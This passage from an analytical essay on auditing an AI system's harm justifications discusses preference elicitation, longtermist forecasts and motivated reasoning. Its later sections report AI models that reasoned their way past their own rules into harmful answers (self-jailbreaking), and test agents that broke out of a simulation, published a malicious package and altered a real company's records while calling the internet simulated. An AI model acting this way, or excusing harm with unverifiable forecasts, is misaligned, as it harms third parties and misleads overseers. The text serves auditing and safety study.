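Several groups have since tested how solid the inferred preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that it's easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and harder to find one that carries over to new choices. They rewrote 100 of the outcomes at seven levels of strength and compared each version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the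 comparisons passed at every step. The test is strict, since even one small dip counts as a failure, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction. The models did best on questions about life and species, where 89% passed with reasoning switched on, which is encouraging for an auditor whose case is about deaths.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) report more worrying results in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models the same questions during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Many of these pairs involved money or animals, so the spread may not be the same for lives in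 two districts. If it were, a model that implied a weight of 1.5 in one setting could imply 0.6 in another, which is more than enough to change the verdict.

It's also unclear how far the answers predict behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of choices they had held back. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. In 51.2% of comparisons, about what chance would give, judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model liked. In a separate comparison, where the outcome stayed the same and only some prompts urged the model to do well, judges preferred the work from those prompts 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better work. Allocating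 vaccines is a choice between outcomes, so it is closer to the original questions than essay writing, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the weights carry over.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) comes closer to testing a harm justification. It studies conflicts in which a model can keep a goal only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the 18 harms range from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

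First they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe, for every pair. From the answers they gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. The two scales matched the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. Only then did they set goals against harms, in 252 conflicts, and measure how strongly the model leaned towards the harmful option. They predicted this lean with a simple sum:

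lean towards harm = α + β₁ × (importance of the goal) − β₂ × (severity of the harm)

The formula explained 55.8% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it. The goals alone explained 23.4%, and the harms alone explained 30.2%. The formula did almost as well when an entire goal (54.4%) or an entire harm (55.7%) was left out of the fitting. This is a good result for three fitted numbers, since the questions behind the scales never compared a goal with a harm. An auditor could measure a system's priorities with questions that don't mention the disputed case, then check whether its decision fits them.

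But nearly half of the variation remains unexplained, and presentation mattered here too. Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios. The model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a software command. In a simulated mailbox where it had to find the facts for itself, the rate fell to 2.8%. In 84% of those mailbox runs the model never resolved the conflict, so the low rate doesn't mean it took the harms more seriously. An auditor reading old logs could easily mistake such inaction for a refusal and infer a false limit on w.

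These results all come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is well behind current systems. The method also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, which many companies don't provide. The scores measure how reliably the model picks one item over another, so a score twice as high doesn't mean the item counts twice as much.

To measure a weight, the auditor has to vary the numbers of lives. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the equivalent point about money, where recovering a trade-off from yes-or-no choices requires varying the prices and fitting a model to the choices. The questions should also resemble the system's real work, with the same instructions and tools. Even then, logged decisions are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

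### Who sets the weights, and when

The system is the worst candidate for setting the welfare weights, because it can work out which ones would justify what it has already done and may have odd priorities. GPT-4o's answers, for example, ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The agency that operates the system is at least answerable for the result, but it also has a reputation to protect and may find it easier to disappoint some districts than others. A legislature or health ministry has more authority to decide how much each person's life counts, but it is slow and may never have considered a case like this one.

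The people affected have the strongest claim to a say, but residents of A have a reason to want a low weight and residents of B a high one. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent everyone, could set the weight instead. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities to match those of such an assembly, and report that doing so reduced political bias. But they simulated the citizens from US census profiles, and a simulated resident of A hasn't agreed to the weight and can't complain about it afterwards.

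It seems best for a public body to set the weights after hearing from both districts, and for the system to use the weights it is given. The timing matters as much as the choice of body. Before anybody knows which district will run short, residents of A and B are in roughly the position of Harsanyi's chooser, so each has a reason to want a rule they could accept in either district. Fixing the weights then also stops the system, the agency and the auditor from adjusting them once they have seen the deaths.

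The objection is that a fixed number ignores differences that matter. The ministry might set every district at 1, and then a flood might close B's only hospital, or a disease might appear that mostly kills infants. The ministry can deal with some of this by fixing a rule instead of a number, in the spirit of Saez and Stantcheva. The rule would list the features that change the weight and how much each one changes it. For anything not on the list, the system could propose an exception in writing before it acts, and would have to apply the same exception to every similar district.

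A long list is easier to exploit, though. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible combinations, and a system that helped write the list could find one that fits only B. A short list will sometimes give the wrong answer in an unusual case. When that happens, the ministry can change the rule for later transfers, but it shouldn't use the new rule to excuse a transfer it has already made.

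## Testing claims about the far future

A ministry can set the welfare weight before any doses are moved, but it can't set F, the 30 lives that greater trust in vaccines will supposedly save in B, because F depends on what people in B do over the next 50 years.

The system reaches 30 lives, two and a half times the deaths in A, by claiming 0.6 lives a year over 50 years. An effect of that size is too small for anyone to notice in a district's death register. The system could just as easily have chosen 500 years, which would have made the total 300 lives. A claim like this can outweigh any present harm, because the number of people is multiplied by the number of years and no one can observe the outcome in time to correct the total.

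### The case for putting the future first

Some philosophers think the multiplication is basically right. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that recorded history covers 5,000 years, while humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. They conclude that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper separates two versions of this view, one about how valuable our actions are and one about what we should do.

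At ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, there would be 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth alone. Greaves and MacAskill also estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved.

The vaccine system's forecast is quite short by these standards. Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion holds even if the far future is taken to start a hundred years from now. But the system's argument has the same structure as theirs, so the objections to theirs may suggest tests for it.

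### Does anyone know what an action will lead to?

The philosopher James Lenman raised the best-known objection in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems obviously good, but she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarizes his argument that many important actions affect who will exist, and that the effects of this spread massively and can't be traced. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concluded that consequences can't be what makes an action right.

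Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) why the effects of an action probably don't fade over time. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived, and everything that child does is then an effect of your helping.

The good and bad effects also don't cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to save one life or end one. The total will differ from zero by about 80 lives on average, and this gap grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves accepts that we can't know which of two actions will in fact turn out better.

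Greaves denies that this matters for expected value, which averages over the possibilities. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. With no reason to favour either, you should give them equal probability, so they cancel out. This relies on a principle of indifference, which has well-known problems. Suppose you know only that someone will pick a book with a single-coloured cover. The chance of red is one half if the options are red and not red, but one in ten if they are ten separate colours. Greaves thinks that a restricted version of the principle survives and that it clearly applies to the old lady case.

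Greaves is more worried about cases with specific reasons on both sides. For example, charities give out bednets to save children from malaria. The children who survive will probably have children of their own, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as 50/50. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. One response she explores is to hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the most permissive rule she considers, an action is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set. That rule will often permit both options.

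People have criticized this position from opposite directions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. A forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that ordinary expected-value verdicts still hold even when there are high stakes nobody can see.

The distinction is useful in an audit even if it is a bit blurry. If the system says that someone it saved in B might grow up to cure cancer, the auditor can reply that one of the 12 dead in A might have done so too. The trust claim is harder to dismiss, because there are real reasons to think that a campaign raises trust in B and that taking vaccines away lowers it in A.

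### How fast the effect fades

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long a deliberate change to the world can be expected to last. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, by a minute amount, which he sets at p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. (This p is unrelated to the outbreak risk in B.)

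The second option only pays off for as long as it makes a difference. Humanity might survive this catastrophe and die in a later one, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take our place. If events like these happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). For a humanity that stays on Earth and enjoys v years of healthy life annually, the sum over all future time is roughly:

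expected value = p × v / r

With v at 6 billion, the extinction project beats public health only if r is below about 0.000000012 per year, a threshold Tarsney calls extremely demanding. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake keeps growing and the threshold rises to about 0.000135. Tarsney deliberately chose a pessimistic p. With p = 10⁻¹⁰ and a hundred times as much value in the solar system, the threshold rises to 0.006 even if humanity never settles other stars.

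The system's claim about B needs the same treatment. Its 30 lives assume that the campaign will still be saving 0.6 lives a year in year 50, with no fading at all. If the effect shrinks by a fraction d each year, the total is:

F = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − d)⁵⁰) / d

| Fading per year | Future lives saved | Net benefit with p = 0 and w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | +20 |
| 2% | 19 | +9 |
| 5% | 11 | +1 |
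| 5.7% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | −4 |

The switching value for F is 10 lives, so the verdict turns on whether trust fades faster than 5.7% a year, or in other words whether the effect halves in less than about 12 years. The system never mentioned a fading rate. (If the auditor credits the 3% outbreak risk measured in untreated districts, 4 future lives are enough, and the transfer can survive fading of up to 15%.)

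Fading also makes the length of the forecast matter much less. With fading at 5% a year, extending the claim from 50 years to 500 raises F only from 11 lives to 12.

The benefit could disappear because trust in B falls back to its old level or because trust everywhere else catches up. If a national programme would have persuaded the same parents five years later, the campaign's effect ends then, even if those parents never lose their trust. If trust decays by 3% a year and there is also a 3% chance each year that the rest of the country catches up, the expected benefit falls by 5.9% a year, just past the break-even point.

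But a single best guess for d can give the wrong answer. Say the auditor thinks fading is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. The average rate is 6%, which gives 9.5 lives, so the transfer fails. But the average of the two results is (19 + 6) / 2 = 12.5 lives, so the transfer passes, because slow fading adds more lives to the 6% estimate than fast fading removes. Averaging the results is correct, but it gives the system a reason to insist on some small chance that the effect never fades.

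### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Long-run calculations also go wrong for mathematical rather than philosophical reasons. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) found that some well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction shrink drastically with their errors corrected.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single period with the total risk over all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would be worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because the 10¹⁶ people only exist if humanity survives for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly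 a hundred thousand times higher. The risk would also have to be low in the other 9,999,999 centuries, which nobody alive today can do much about.

Another mistake is to leave out every danger except the one under discussion. Thorstad takes a published estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. The estimate assumes that once people avoid a biological catastrophe, nothing else will wipe them out for a million years. The best-case cost rises to $50 with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. The cost rises 2,000-fold without any change to the estimate of biological risk. Strangely, the more dangerous you think the future is, the less you gain by removing any single danger,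 a point that *High risk, low reward* develops.

The last mistake is to assume that the future will hold as many people as it could. Birth rates are falling nearly everywhere, and in one projection that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. He doesn't treat this projection as certain.

His critics think he is too pessimistic about the risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the yearly chance of extinction might be far below 0.1%, and that if two estimates seem equally credible, the lower one should dominate the long-run calculation. The same averaging effect occurs with the fading rates.

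The figure of 0.6 lives a year could contain all three mistakes. The system may have assumed that one campaign keeps control of public opinion for 50 years, that the diseases will still be around in 2070, and that B will have as many children then as now. An auditor can check the last assumption against an ordinary population forecast in an afternoon.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose the system answers the fading argument by adding a 1% chance that trust never fades and extending the forecast to 10,000 years. That adds 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 lives, five times the deaths in A. Tarsney's model gives a similar result. Allowing for uncertainty about r and space settlement makes the case for the long-run option much stronger, but on some plausible assumptions that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

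Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) takes this to its conclusion. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to pay him back with far more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Say Pascal admits a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers, and the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life:

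10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 days

A thousand happy days are worth more than a wallet, so if Pascal follows expected value, he should hand over his wallet. If he decides the mugger is a thousand times less believable, the mugger can offset this by promising a thousand times as many days.

An AI system could claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that better trust in vaccines prevents a pandemic that would end humanity. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected benefit is 100 lives, which outweighs the 12. At one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit is only 0.1 lives, and nobody has any way to tell which of the two probabilities is more accurate.

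*In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, makes a serious case that a chance, however tiny, of something good enough can be better than a certain modest benefit. Most people would prefer a 99% chance of saving a hundred lives to saving ten for certain, and would then prefer a slightly lower chance of saving a thousand. If each trade is an improvement, so is the whole series, and if each lowers the chance by 1% of its previous value, after 1,375 trades the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. To avoid the conclusion, you have to refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject the conclusion can find their choices depending on things they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

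The main replies all have a cost:

- You can ignore probabilities below some threshold. But nobody knows where to put it, and a polluter could split one serious risk into a thousand negligible ones.
- You can put a ceiling on how much value any outcome can have. Close to the ceiling, saving a billion people then counts for almost nothing.
- You can insist that a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows. This works well against muggers. It works less well against the claim that the future could be huge, which rests on ordinary facts about the Earth and the Sun.
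- You can point out that paying the mugger might just as easily cause a disaster of the same size. This works only if the two possibilities really are equally likely.

The auditor doesn't need to decide which side is right. Wilkinson's argument takes the probabilities as given, so it offers no reason to accept one just because the system produced it. The auditor should ask which data led to "one in a trillion" and what would have changed it to one in a quadrillion. If there is no answer, the figure is not a probability that can be multiplied by the claimed benefit. An agency can also limit the weight it gives to benefits that cannot be checked.

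### How good are long-range forecasts?

There is little direct evidence. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists judged the chances of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the researchers later compared the answers with what happened. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise hadn't helped even at short range.

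So expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Most borders don't move in any given decade, so someone who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. The longest forecasts covered 25 years, half the period the system is claiming. The forecasts were also about whether something would happen, while the system is forecasting how much difference one campaign will make. That is harder, because even in 50 years nobody will be able to observe the campaign's effect directly, as they could a change in a border.

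Tetlock's earlier research is the source of a popular claim that experts' forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years. Tarsney thinks this claim overstates the findings, because accuracy declined towards chance but stayed significantly above it. He also knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

*How feasible is long-range forecasting*, a 2019 study by Luke Muehlhauser for the funder Open Philanthropy, looked at past attempts to predict ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and few came with a stated degree of confidence. One exception, listed by Open Philanthropy, is a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so the prediction was fairly close, but population changes more slowly than most things people try to forecast.

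Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if people stop collecting the data, as Open Philanthropy also notes. If the system's forecast is about trust, the agency should make sure someone will still be asking the same survey question in 2050.

Forecasts that depend on many steps have another weakness. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, argues that the long-range entries read more like opinion polls than predictions, because each extra step adds another way for the answer to change. Until the system breaks F = 30 into steps, an auditor should similarly treat it as a record of what the system believes.

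### What the auditor can ask for

For the trust claim, the steps might be:

1. The campaign raised trust in B.
2. Parents with more trust get more vaccines for their children.
3. They keep doing so after the campaign staff leave.
4. The diseases keep circulating, so the vaccines prevent deaths.
5. Without the campaign, B would not have caught up anyway.

Each step sounded fairly safe on its own, but if each has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Multiplying that by 30 gives 9.8 lives, slightly below break-even.

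The auditor can misuse this calculation too. Dividing any forecast into enough steps brings the result close to zero, and a failed step often reduces the benefit without removing it. If B would have caught up after 20 years, for example, the campaign still produces a benefit for those 20 years. The list is more useful for deciding what to check than for producing a number.

The early steps should have observable effects before the ruling. If trust rose, more parents in B should be bringing their children for routine vaccinations within a year. The auditor should ask the system to predict in writing how large the increase will be, and then compare B with similar districts that had no campaign. The count has to exclude the 10,000 doses, because they would raise uptake in B even if everyone there still distrusted vaccines.

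Suppose uptake rises noticeably in 80% of districts where a claim like this is true and in 20% of those where it is false. A rise then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and no rise divides them by four. Finding no rise is probably more useful, because if nothing has changed after a year, it's hard to see where the next 49 years of benefits would come from.

However, a rise in the first year doesn't show that the effect will last. After one year, an effect that fades by 5% annually is at 95% of its original size, and one that fades by 10% is at 90%, a difference too small to detect by surveying a single district. Older campaigns are a better source for the fading rate. If districts with a campaign eight years ago started out 10 percentage points ahead of their neighbours and are now 6 points ahead, the effect has been fading by about 6% a year. If the system argues that its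 own campaign was better, it has to say what was different.

The system should state its discount rate separately from its fading rate. Fading is a fact about the world, but the discount rate, which sets how much less a later benefit counts, is at least partly a value judgment. The system used a discount rate of 0% without mentioning it. The 2003 edition of the American Circular A-4 calls for estimates at both 3% and 7%. Even with no fading, F would be about 16 lives at 3% and below 9 at 7%, which are on opposite sides of the break-even point.

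Zero may well be the right discount rate for lives. At 3% a year, one death today would outweigh two million deaths in 500 years, which is hard to defend if the only difference between the victims is when they were born. Discounting for the chance that the benefit never arrives is more reasonable, but the fading rate already accounts for that chance, so the auditor shouldn't subtract it twice.

Rival claims about the long run should be tested in the same way as the system's own. If distrust in A causes 0.4 deaths a year for 50 years, that is 20 deaths, which reduces the net future benefit from 30 lives to exactly the 10 the transfer needs. Some of the 12 would also have had children, and a 50-year calculation should include those children.

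The auditor has to hold these stories to the same standard, or they become an easy way to defeat any forecast. If trust is falling in district A and rising in district B, there should be missed vaccinations in A and extra ones in B within a year. The auditor should credit a story only if there is evidence of the change it predicts, even if that means crediting only the system's story.

### Is ignoring the far future a value judgement?

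A longtermist could object that all of this is biased against future people. When the auditor sets F to zero, the total is the same as if people alive in 2060 didn't count. Unlike the families in A, the people whom the campaign might save in 2060 can't complain to the auditor, since some of them don't exist yet.

Giving a forecast no credit is different from giving future people no weight, and new evidence can reveal the difference. If older campaigns turn out to have kept saving lives for 20 years, an auditor who set F at zero only for lack of evidence will raise it, while one who gave future people no weight would leave it at zero.

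That answers the objection reasonably well for a claim like F, which has early signs and older cases to learn from. It is a much weaker answer for claims about centuries, which have neither. A rule that demands evidence will always give those claims no weight, and in practice that is hard to distinguish from not caring about the far future. Some of the claims could be true, and if Greaves and MacAskill are right about the stakes, the true ones matter more than anything else in the audit.

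An agency can partly make up for this by spending openly on the distant future, for instance on asteroid detection, where a mistaken forecast wastes money. In the vaccine case, the forecast is used to excuse 12 deaths. It seems right to demand more evidence for that, but this is also a value judgement, and the auditor should say so in the ruling.

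## Telling motivated reasoning from honest uncertainty

An auditor can test p, w and F thoroughly and still not know their true values when the ruling is due. The system may also have been uncertain when it moved the doses, and given its best guesses. Or it may have decided on the transfer first and then looked for numbers to support it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means selecting or interpreting evidence to reach a conclusion one already favours. The justification could look the same in both cases.

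### The reason that justifies and the reason that moved

Philosophers distinguish the reason that justifies an act from the reason that moved someone to do it. A surgeon might operate because she wants the fee, on a patient who needs the operation anyway. The vaccine system's reasons could differ in the same way. If its developer trained it partly on the number of campaigns it completed, it might have sent the doses to B just to complete another campaign, even if B really did face a 10% risk of an outbreak.

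So evidence of motivated reasoning removes one source of support for the transfer, but it doesn't show that the transfer was wrong. Nobody can check the 10% directly, so anyone who accepts it is partly trusting the system's judgement. If the system would have written "10%" whatever its files contained, the figure is no evidence about the risk in B.

A log of the system's reasoning may not be enough to tell motivated reasoning from honest uncertainty. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that this record can be a faithful account of how a model reasoned and still mislead the reader, because the model was reasoning toward a fixed conclusion.

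A better clue is whether the system's action changes when the evidence does. An honest reasoner bases its actions on beliefs it formed from the evidence, so strong enough contrary evidence should change what it does. A motivated reasoner settles on the action first, and contrary evidence mostly changes its excuse. An auditor who can run the system again can test for this by changing the evidence.

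### Models trained to break their rules

Usually nobody knows for certain why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers can get around this by training a model to favour certain answers, so that they know the motive in advance, and then studying the reasons it gives.

Howe and Carroll did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers so that it learns to produce more of them. In one setting, they rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. In four others, they rewarded a harmless preference, such as choosing a safe option over a risky one. Over ten rounds of training, they tested the models with written principles that required the opposite of the rewarded behavior.

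As training went on, the models followed the principles less and distorted them more. A model trained to play safe argued its way around principles that called for risk, and a model trained to take risks did the same with principles that called for safety. Opposite preferences produced the same kind of distortion, which is good evidence that the trained preference was driving the arguments.

One model that had learned to comply with harmful requests justified writing a racist essay by reasoning that it would make people angry, which would raise awareness and eventually lead to social change against racism. The vaccine system's claim about trust is quite similar, because it also justifies a harm now with a later social benefit that depends on steps nobody can check. The essay is a single example, though, and doesn't show how often models reason this way.

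To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers scored a sample of 50, matching the model's score exactly on 27 and within a point on 46. That's decent agreement, but the model's scoring relied on signs like logical jumps and vague statements, so it might miss a well-made motivated argument.

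The design also made motivated reasoning more likely, because in the main tests on the harmless preferences, the prompt asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles. When the researchers just told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

That study gave its models the principles only at test time. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for giving harmful answers to requests written as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reward training. By the end, the rates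 were about equal.

But the models reasoned very differently. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the rules argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without the extra rules did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all. Teaching the rules did little to prevent the behaviour in the end, but it made excuses much more common. So when a system argues carefully that a rule doesn't apply, an auditor shouldn't assume that it took the rule seriously.

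Khursheed and colleagues also tried three versions of the rules, which gave the model different reasons, or no reason, to follow them. The choice of version made little difference to how often the model reasoned its way around the rules. All of these results come from one fairly small model, and the researchers describe the reward for harmful answers as very contrived.

Something similar can happen when nobody rewards harmful answers. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason about maths, science or code. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, most complied with between 60% and 95%. In roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where a model complied, it had reasoned its way past its own objections. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model supposed that the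 user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other models speculated that complying might have good outcomes.

This doesn't seem like honest uncertainty about the user. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to label the requests as safe or unsafe, the models got 95% to 99% right. The problem may be fairly easy to fix in small models, since adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one small model's training raised its refusal rate above 95%.

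### Anthropic changes its mind

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these exercises, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the real internet open. With one that Anthropic found in August, there were four incidents:

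- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated system.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and downloaded and altered its user records.
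- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times during the session, but the command for doing so didn't work.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took them at their word. In September it withdrew this reading, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

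A company investigating its own product has a stake in what it finds. Anthropic has therefore signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

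### Four tests of a stated belief

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the attack, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or about 1% of the time. It had treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the other 27%.

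Even a gap this large doesn't prove bias, because Mythos 5 had been told that it was in a simulation and the fresh copies hadn't. Someone with good grounds to expect a simulation will reasonably read an ambiguous clue as part of it. Giving the copies the original instructions along with each output would have made the comparison fairer.

The answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain away. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when it published the package, at around action 1,400. The evidence that the internet was real had been growing all that time, so honest doubts should have grown too. (The figure later recovered to around 30%, after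 the software had condensed the model's working record for a second time.)

The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the rate at which the model acknowledged harm rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding given that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, with no new evidence about the target. After admissions like this, the model backed away from them in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

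An auditor can look for the same movement in the vaccine case. If someone questions the transfer and the system responds by raising p to 15% without any new data about B, it is fitting the number to its conclusion. One suspicious answer isn't enough to show motivated reasoning, because Anthropic found that small changes in wording could change the replies.

The most useful test was to rerun the model from a chosen point with edited evidence. Anthropic went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was genuine, such as real certificate information. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The attack therefore probably did not depend on what the model said it believed.

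One edit did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route. It made explicit, in a line of output, that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. So Mythos 5 did respond to evidence, but it needed far more than a system about to attack strangers should need.

A more ordinary explanation than a hidden motive is that the model tends to continue whatever it's already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came in between. For an audit, it may not matter much which explanation is right, because in both cases the premise in the justification is not what kept the system going.

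Finally, Anthropic studied the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. One tool translates these numbers into short English descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to the environment as simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool also detected stable signs of rationalisation in 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and one like "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise what the model was writing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence, which seems right.

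Anthropic mostly used language models to classify the answers behind all of these percentages, and it has more confidence in the comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

### Careless or motivated?

Opus 4.7's results on the same tests were quite different. It had recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When given extra evidence that the company was real, the model still accessed the company's systems in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

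The model's belief that it had permission seems to have mattered, but it never checked, and it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to access a real company's systems, it conceded every time that nobody had. This looks more like carelessness than motivated reasoning. The failure is still serious, but a system that gives up a premise when questioned is much easier to correct than one that replaces it with another.

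The internal research model was somewhere in between. It spent about 50,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it had found a replica of the entire internet. It counted 31% of its observations as evidence of a real system, while fresh copies of the model counted 66%. It stopped attacking once it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the name was fictitious.

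Unlike Mythos 5, this model admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic asked about it. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Apparently, it had made excuses partly because it had no honest way to stop.

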